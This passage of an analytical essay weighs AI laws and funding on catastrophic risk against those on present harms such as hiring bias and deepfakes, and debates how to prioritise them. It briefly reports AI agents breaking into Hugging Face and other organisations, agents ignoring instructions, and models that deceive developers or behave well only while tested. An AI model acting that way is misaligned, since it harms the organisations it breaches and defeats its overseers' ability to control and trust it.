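| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

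The audit is the most demanding of these rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The fines are small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

Legislators had wanted stricter laws. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In New York, pressure from the technology industry helped weaken the final text of the bill, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An official analysis for the California State Assembly lists similar cuts to SB 53, including one that limited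 some kinds of critical incident to those that result in harm.

That cut could matter a great deal. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a cybersecurity test, and nobody is known to have been hurt. A company arguably would not have to report such a break-in under SB 53, so people who fear extinction have not won very much here.

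These laws would also do little for most victims of present harms. If a hiring program wrongly rejects a million people because of their age, nobody dies and no property is lost, so this is not a catastrophic risk under these laws. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, pointed out the same gap in SB 1047. A model could meet that bill's safety standard and still fail the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety problem. Satisfying the Blueprint would not rule out a disaster either.

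### Where the laws on present harms stand

By early December 2026, laws on present harms had fared very differently:

| Law | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Software used in areas such as hiring, credit and education | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk products | AI safety components in regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |
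| EU ban on AI "nudification" and child abuse images | Systems that make realistic intimate images without consent, or images of child abuse | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and more | Replaced before it took effect; a weaker law starts in January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 |
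| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes | Signed in May 2025; platforms have had to remove images within 48 hours since May 2026 |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the high-risk rules were delayed because technical standards were not ready and governments had been slow to set up national authorities. It argues that applying the rules on time would have raised costs too much. The rules will therefore not protect someone whom a biased program turns down for a job in 2027.

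The AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They require developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control. A critic could fairly say that Europe dealt with catastrophic risks first, though legislators chose that order in 2024, well before the high-risk rules were delayed. Developers of large models can also rely on a code of practice that experts wrote in under a year, whereas the high-risk rules need detailed standards for many kinds of software and machinery.

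The Omnibus did include some measures against present harms. It added the ban on nudification and child abuse images, and it lets more companies use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to check their systems for bias, though it doesn't require them to check.

Colorado retreated further. Its 2024 law would have required companies that make or use AI for important decisions to take care to prevent discrimination. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and the Justice Department (2026) joined the case on xAI's side. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April. Four days later legislators introduced a replacement, which passed the state senate by 34 votes to 1 and the house by 57 to 6. The governor signed it on 14 May.

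Colorado's new law removes the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a woman whom a hiring program helps to reject will instead receive a plain explanation of the program's role within 30 days. She can also correct false information about herself and ask for a human to reconsider. These rights are useful, but they won't show her whether the program rejects most women over fifty, because each applicant sees only her own case. If she finds out another way, she can still sue under older discrimination laws.

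Colorado's legislators also shelved three bills in 2026 that would have restricted police access to data that could identify people, including one on cameras that read number plates. The Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* lists them.

Laws on chatbots and deepfakes did much better. Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, two weeks after SB 53. It requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and it lets people who are harmed sue the company. New York's law on catastrophic risk expressly creates no such right. Congress passed the Take It Down Act with only two votes against it in the House.

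### Britain drops bias

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. More than a hundred organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital-rights groups, complained in an open letter that the summit focused too much on speculative risks and shut out the people AI was already affecting. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, made a similar point while in Britain for the summit. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

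On paper, the British government included present harms in its AI safety work. LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* quotes Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promising that the new AI Safety Institute would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

In February 2025 a different government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "disappointing", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in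 AI*.

Fortune (2025) reported that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted the institute's work wouldn't change, and that its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If they were right, the institute had never done much of the work on bias that Sunak promised, and the renaming merely made that official; otherwise, it gave up some of that work in 2025.

Fear of extinction is harder to blame for the change. The government dropped the word "safety" as well as bias, in the same week that US vice-president JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The new remit also still covered several present harms. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) listed fraud and child sexual abuse alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Later that year Parliament made it a crime to create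 an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent. British ministers seem to have been willing to act against criminal uses of AI, but much less willing to look for unfairness in its legal use by employers and public bodies.

### What the companies promise

The frameworks that the state laws require began as voluntary documents, and the preamble to SB 53 acknowledges that the major developers already had them. Most cover the same dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. If a model becomes capable enough in one of these areas, the company promises to add safeguards or hold the model back.

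Silva and Oduro point out that most frameworks have no such trigger for discrimination. A company could discover that its model gives worse advice to Black users about housing or jobs, and its framework would not require it to stop and fix the problem. They found two exceptions. Under NVIDIA's framework, "unlawful discrimination at scale" triggers a compulsory review by an ethics committee. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory results.

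The beliefs of the companies' leaders may explain some of this. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said just before the Bletchley summit that doomsday warnings were a distraction, while several leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have given such warnings. But Cohere also sells to employers and banks, which can be sued for discrimination and would want some reassurance about it.

Companies also test for bias outside these frameworks, but without a trigger for it, bias is less likely to delay a release. The new state laws could widen this difference, because they make companies keep their promises about catastrophic risks but require none about discrimination.

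### Where the money goes

Open Philanthropy's grants of more than $205 million for work on advanced AI, mentioned earlier, come to roughly $110 million a year. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, promised $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, to a programme called Humanity AI.

The two sums are close, but they measure different things. Open Philanthropy's total covers only its own grants, not those of other donors who worry about extinction. Humanity AI's total is a pledge by ten funders for work on education, culture, democracy, work and security, so some of it could go to a project on AI and the arts that does nothing for people harmed by a biased program. It is also unclear how much the foundations would have given to these causes anyway.

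Warnings about extinction do not seem to have made big foundations lose interest in present harms. Ten of them promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. Several of them later joined Humanity AI.

US researchers have lost public money for a reason unrelated to talk of extinction. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic research, began cancelling grants connected with misinformation or diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). A computer scientist who studied racial bias could easily lose a grant this way. Any resulting drop in papers on bias would not be the fault of the AI safety movement.

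A little money can have a large effect if it pays for the right people. In 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was helping to fund fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant catastrophes. Horizon replied that it did not tell its fellows what to work on.

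If the fellows were meant to bring about a federal law on extinction, they have not succeeded. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* called federal AI legislation unlikely in the near term, while the deepfake law passed easily. Fellows could still affect hearings, amendments and senators' questions, which would not show up in a list of new laws.

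### Why rules on bias lost ground

Legislators passed several laws on deepfakes and chatbots while they weakened or postponed rules on discrimination. If fear of extinction had pushed present harms off the agenda, the laws on deepfakes and chatbots should have stalled or been weakened too. This suggests looking for a reason that discrimination was harder to legislate about.

One difference is that SB 53 puts its main duties on a handful of very rich developers, while Colorado's 2024 law would have applied to ordinary employers, lenders and landlords that use AI for important decisions. Many more businesses would have had to pay under Colorado's law, so it had many more opponents. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, opponents complained about costs, and technology companies warned that they might avoid the state. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026)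 notes that Governor Jared Polis already had "reservations" when he signed the law.

OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, a law on catastrophic risk, and called it one of the strongest of its kind. OpenAI may sincerely want good rules, it may be seeking the regulatory capture that critics suspect, or it may just be relieved that the law requires little more than the company already does.

Work on bias also faces political opposition that work on deepfakes does not. When the Justice Department joined the case against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, one of its officials said such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Another said America had to remove barriers to innovation to win the AI race. Neither official mentioned extinction. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* connects the case with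 Donald Trump's December 2025 order, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In the order, Trump criticised Colorado's law by name but told officials not to propose overriding state laws that protect children.

People who warn about extinction share some opponents with people concerned about present harms. One of the attacks that Johnston collected in September 2026 was the claim that existing liability law makes new regulation of AI unnecessary. Opponents of a law on biased hiring software could use the same argument just as well.

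Musk is the best example for anyone who suspects a connection between the two causes. He has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity and he publicly supported SB 1047, yet his company xAI sued to stop Colorado's law on discrimination. But xAI would have had to obey that law, and its interest in avoiding the expense is enough to explain the lawsuit.

### Has anyone traded one for the other?

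Colorado has not passed a law on catastrophic risk, so it did not trade its discrimination law for one. The three states that have passed one, California, New York and Illinois, have also been fairly active on present harms. California and New York have chatbot laws, and since January 2026 Illinois has banned employers from using AI that discriminates. This is weak evidence that the two kinds of law help each other, because all three states have Democratic governments that favor regulation. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a legislature can pass only one kind.

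Illinois comes closest to such a trade. SB 315 bars local governments from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York City has required companies to check hiring software for bias since 2023. SB 315, a law about catastrophic risk, could block a similar rule in Chicago. California's equivalent provision blocks only local rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk. To find out whether Illinois's legislators gave up local power to win the industry's support, someone would have to examine the bill's drafts and ask the people who negotiated it.

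Newsom also used present harms as a reason to veto SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks. He complained that its requirements did not depend on whether a system made important decisions or handled sensitive data. A year later he signed SB 53, whose requirements don't depend on this either, and then vetoed a bill to limit employers' use of AI to discipline and dismiss workers.

Some measures have tried to serve both causes. SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing centre for research that is "safe and equitable", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. One of the bill's sponsors, Encode, began in 2020 as a student campaign against the use of algorithms to decide who gets bail. Its supporters might see this history as proof that the same people can care about both dangers, though a critic might say the group has shifted some of its time from bias to catastrophe.

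Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI went much further. As Wang notes, its use of "safety" covered civil rights and jobs as well as biological weapons. Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office, so people worried about biased software or engineered plagues both lost it.

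## Must anyone choose between the two concerns?

Someone who worries about both biased software and human extinction has to work out whether the same research, tests and laws could reduce both dangers, and which danger should come first when they can't.

### When small harms add up

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns about existential risk "are different" from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not think "existentially serious". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes this as an example of separating the two concerns, which she considers a mistake. Most writers on existential risk, she says, imagine a *decisive* catastrophe, a single abrupt event such as a superintelligence seizing control. She adds the possibility of an *accumulative* catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions weaken the economy, politics and public trust over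 the years. A shock that a healthier society would have survived then causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes have made people doubt whatever they see, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into networks through household gadgets. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe official announcements riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars, all without a superintelligence.

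If a collapse like this is possible, someone working on deepfakes or surveillance is also reducing existential risk. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to study how such harms compound as seriously as they study superintelligence, but she proposes different controls for the two dangers. She suggests international controls on superintelligence like those on nuclear weapons. She wants many regulators to handle accumulating harms, each watching one sector and sharing data, as financial regulators do to spot trouble spreading between banks.

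The weakest part of Kasirzadeh's argument is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing Covid-19, which disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, but not why people could never rebuild, and the world did recover from Covid.

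Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in her scenario makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or their privacy would organise, vote and protest, and some of that would slow the damage. He makes the same complaint about *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Kulveit and colleagues describe people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over more of the work. Jedlička is right that a forecast should include resistance, which makes such a decline less likely but can come too late.

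The accumulative view brings the two concerns closer, but it gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about a present harm only if that harm could help bring society down. A program that rejects a qualified woman because of her sex treats her unjustly even if society stays stable. Kasirzadeh accepts that many social harms have no existential implications.

### What should "safety" include?

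In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar, the philosopher who criticised the TESCREAL account, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, asked who sets the goals. They also asked why big AI companies were apparently investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current products. They argued that technical research alone could not make AI safe, and called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. A technical test of a hiring program might check whether it scores men and women equally. A sociotechnical study would also look at whether managers ever overrule it and whether rejected applicants can complain to anyone.

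Alignment research itself provides a mathematical argument for asking "on whose terms?". *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports that Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT presented it at a workshop Lazar helped to organise. He and Simon Zhuang had proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that pursues only some of the things a person cares about will eventually leave that person arbitrarily badly off. This happens because the system keeps sacrificing what its goal leaves out to get more of what its goal includes.

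The same proof works if the things left out matter to different people. Imagine a program that sets a city's traffic lights to minimise drivers' journey times. It will keep shortening the time pedestrians get to cross as long as this saves drivers time, leaving pedestrians worse off than before. Members of the audience pointed out that the proof assumes the interests are independent. Drivers also walk, so the result may be less bleak in practice.

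At the same workshop, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described a case in which work on alignment also reduced bias. His team asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They trained one model on the public's rules and another on rules the company's researchers had written. The two performed equally well, and the one trained on the public's rules was slightly less biased.

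Sometimes a measure against one danger makes the other worse. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers trained some models to be systematically subordinate to human authorities. These models were less inclined to behave in ways that would be catastrophic in a very powerful AI, but users could more easily get them to do other harmful things.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count all this research as AI safety, because it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They point out that hate speech and bomb-making instructions from a language model have the same cause, the text it learned from. In their view, AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, researchers should present both kinds of work at the same conferences, and funders should judge each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent.

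This definition may worry some readers because it removes the *automatic* priority of catastrophic risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes will still come first if it prevents more harm than other work, though they suspect that it doesn't.

The definition also leaves out some of what the ethics community wants. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that holding companies accountable is mainly about justice for people AI has harmed, which is a different goal from reducing harm. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society expressed a similar reservation in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), noting that Kamala Harris's 2023 speech called for addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk" but still based policy on "safe AI". For example, someone who thinks employers should not let software choose their staff at all will not be satisfied with a safer version.

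### Reports, audits and lawsuits

People who disagree about definitions can still support the same policies. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues found a lot of overlap in what the different camps want from AI (*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, 2025). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed the few papers that seriously discuss both fields and found that about three quarters of those from each side address whether tests of AI systems prove what they are supposed to.

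Incident reporting lets a regulator notice that several companies are having the same problem. It works well when an agent breaks out of a test environment, because engineers can say what happened and when, but badly for discrimination, because each rejection looks like an ordinary decision. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the general point that harm can build up through repeated use without any single event clearly breaking a rule. To help victims of bias, companies would have to report statistics as well as incidents.

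**Independent audits** can find such patterns. An auditor can send a hiring program thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or test whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon. Audits are less reassuring about superintelligence, because a model that can recognise a test may behave well until the test is over. Ethics researchers have developed many auditing methods, yet Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only one of the 21 ethics papers that try to join the fields discusses public oversight of this kind, compared with 13 of the 38 such safety papers.

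**Liability** makes a company compensate the people it harms, which reports and audits don't, and gives it a reason to be careful before it releases a product. But after an extinction there would be nobody left to sue, and even in smaller disasters the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company is worth. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more from a $100 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one. People who fear catastrophe therefore also need rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

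The same research can also serve both concerns. Roytburg and Miller link the ethics community's work on transparency with the safety community's work on interpretability. A technique that shows why a model rejected someone's loan application might also show that a model is deceiving its overseers. They also report a common complaint among engineers that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a system. Working together might force both sides to be more specific.

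Lazar went further in a 2023 essay with Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan. They thought the greatest danger came from the people who control AI. MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk* describes their view that the best protection against extinction was to build research communities that deal with better-understood risks. This argument is good if a catastrophe would come from people misusing systems much like today's, but it is weaker if the threat is a superintelligence, because remedies that work on existing models may not work on one.

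### Eight expected lives or ten

When no single project can serve both causes, someone with a limited budget has to choose. One common method is to compare expected values, found by multiplying the size of each possible result by its probability. Kasirzadeh gives the example of a chatbot with a 1% chance per consultation of giving bad medical advice, which leads to an average of $500,000 in claims, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

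Suppose a donor can afford only one of two grants. One would pay for alignment research that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that saves eight lives on average. The other would pay for better safeguards on chatbots used by suicidal people, and would reliably save ten lives. If all that matters is the expected number of lives saved, the donor should choose the chatbot grant.

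Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer:

| Cut in the chance of extinction | People counted | Expected lives saved by the alignment grant | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 billion alive now | 8 | Chatbots |
| 2 in 1 billion | 8 billion alive now | 16 | Alignment |
| 1 in 10 billion | 8 billion alive now | 0.8 | Chatbots |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 billion alive now and 1 trillion in the future | 1,008 | Alignment |
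| 1 in 100 billion | 8 billion alive now and 1 trillion in the future | about 10.1 | Alignment, barely |

Nobody can measure the figures in the left-hand column, because we would need to watch billions of worlds where the donor made the grant and billions where they didn't. We can't even be sure the grant would reduce the risk. People who feared superintelligence helped start companies that are now trying to build it, so a well-meant grant could make extinction more likely. The expected loss would then be enormous if we count a trillion future people.

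More evidence would help with that problem, but it wouldn't settle whether to count future generations. Longtermists would count them, while others think that never existing harms nobody. People who hold the second view may still prioritise preventing extinction. A research programme that cut the risk from 10% to 9.9% would save an expected eight million lives among people already alive.

Some critics would rank problems by urgency instead. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued that a "global priority" should be urgent as well as important. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) likewise recommends dealing with more urgent harms first, because researchers have limited resources. But if a remedy takes ten years to develop, a danger ten years away is already urgent. Brookings also cited signs that AI progress had slowed, but progress over the past year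 has made that a poor reason to wait.

### Justice, victims and tiny probabilities

Adding up expected lives leaves out who caused the harm. If a company's software unfairly rejects a thousand applicants, the company owes them a remedy. It can't fund alignment research instead, just as a driver who runs someone over can't settle the matter by donating to road safety. Roytburg and Miller describe the critics' fear as "deferred justice", in which fair treatment must wait until someone has dealt with a speculative future danger.

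This argument is convincing about what a company or a court should do, but less so about what a donor who has harmed nobody should do. Justice can also be a reason to worry about extinction. If a few companies risk everyone's lives for profit, they wrong billions of people who had no say.

A related reply is that people already harmed by AI have a stronger claim on our help than people it might harm one day. When miners are trapped underground, we pay for the rescue without asking whether the money would save more lives elsewhere, and most of us would think badly of someone who did ask.

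The comparison supports helping existing victims more than it supports preventing present harms. A rule against biased hiring software mostly protects next year's applicants, whom nobody can identify yet. The victims of an extinction next year would be real people, including nearly everyone reading this. The reply may weaken the claims of unborn generations, but it doesn't weaken those of the eight billion people already alive.

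The method also gives absurd answers when probabilities are tiny. A stranger might offer to save a trillion trillion people by magic in return for your wallet. However unlikely he is to do it, he can always name a number large enough to make paying him the better bet. Giving him the wallet would still be a mistake, which is some reason to distrust any argument that works the same way.

Safety researchers such as Hubinger answer that they don't think the probability of catastrophe is tiny. They argue that one grant changes it only slightly, but voting isn't absurd just because one vote barely affects an election. This is a good answer if there is evidence that the research programme as a whole would make people noticeably safer. If the benefit of the whole programme is also a one-in-a-billion guess, the comparison with the stranger still applies.

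A large donor who cares only about the expected number of lives saved might still fund work on both extinction risk and present harms, because the first few researchers to study a neglected problem usually achieve more than the thousandth. But at some point the donor will have money for only one more grant and will have to choose between the two.

### Where the arguments part

People could rank the two grants differently because they have different values or because they expect different things to happen. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find out which difference matters more in debates about AI. They used transcripts of 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026, in which Fridman interviews scientists, executives and other guests at length.

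Two language models independently broke each guest's argument into its premises, including some left unspoken, and a third combined the results. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They found 1,943 conclusions about AI. Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same subject and had the models identify the underlying disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else.

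| What the underlying disagreement was about | Extinction | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| What will happen | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| What is true now | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| What is good or bad | 11% | 7% | 33% |

The speakers' disagreement about extinction was mostly over forecasts and causes, and the rest was over definitions. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who dismisses the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks doom is almost certain, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final.

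Values seemed to matter more for relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of the companion app Replika, argued that chatbots can reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist, did not dispute this but thought real human contact was better. The sample on relationships was small, though, so the larger role of values could be due to chance.

The models' reading of the arguments seems fairly reliable, since two human reviewers checked 200 of them and had no reservations about 196. But the study compares optimists with pessimists, not the safety community with the ethics community. A critic who wants to put bias first may be pessimistic about every subject in the table. The three subjects also didn't include bias, and guests on one podcast don't represent everyone in the debate.

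Even so, the results make it less likely that people dismiss the risk of extinction because they care less about humanity, or fear it because they have unusual values. They suggest that people disagree more about the unmeasurable figure in the alignment grant than about the value of a life. Evidence about how AI systems behave could therefore change some people's minds about what to fund, though not those of people who object on grounds of justice.

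### When a speculative danger becomes a present harm

Loss of control has already caused harm. In 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other organisations, which then had to investigate and repair real systems. People usually class loss of control as a future danger, but it also belongs with present harms such as fraud and discrimination.

"Speculative" can mean that something hasn't happened yet, that there is little evidence for it, or just that it sounds like science fiction. Agents that ignore their instructions are no longer speculative in any of these senses, but extinction is still speculative in the first sense. Nobody has seen an agent resist every attempt to stop it, and a break-in at a software company is far less severe than the attack on three continents' power supplies in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

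The two concerns overlap most in cyberattacks. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers while working on another task, and surgeons have to postpone operations. The patients need compensation, the hospital needs better security, and alignment researchers need to know why the agent did it. One investigation could help them all. A company that learns to keep its agents inside a test environment reduces the risk of both another break-in and a larger loss of control.

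Better containment of AI doesn't help a woman whom a hiring program rejects because of her age, because the program was already under its owner's control and doing the job it was bought to do. Finding the bias takes an audit, and the money that pays for it can't also pay for research on superintelligence.
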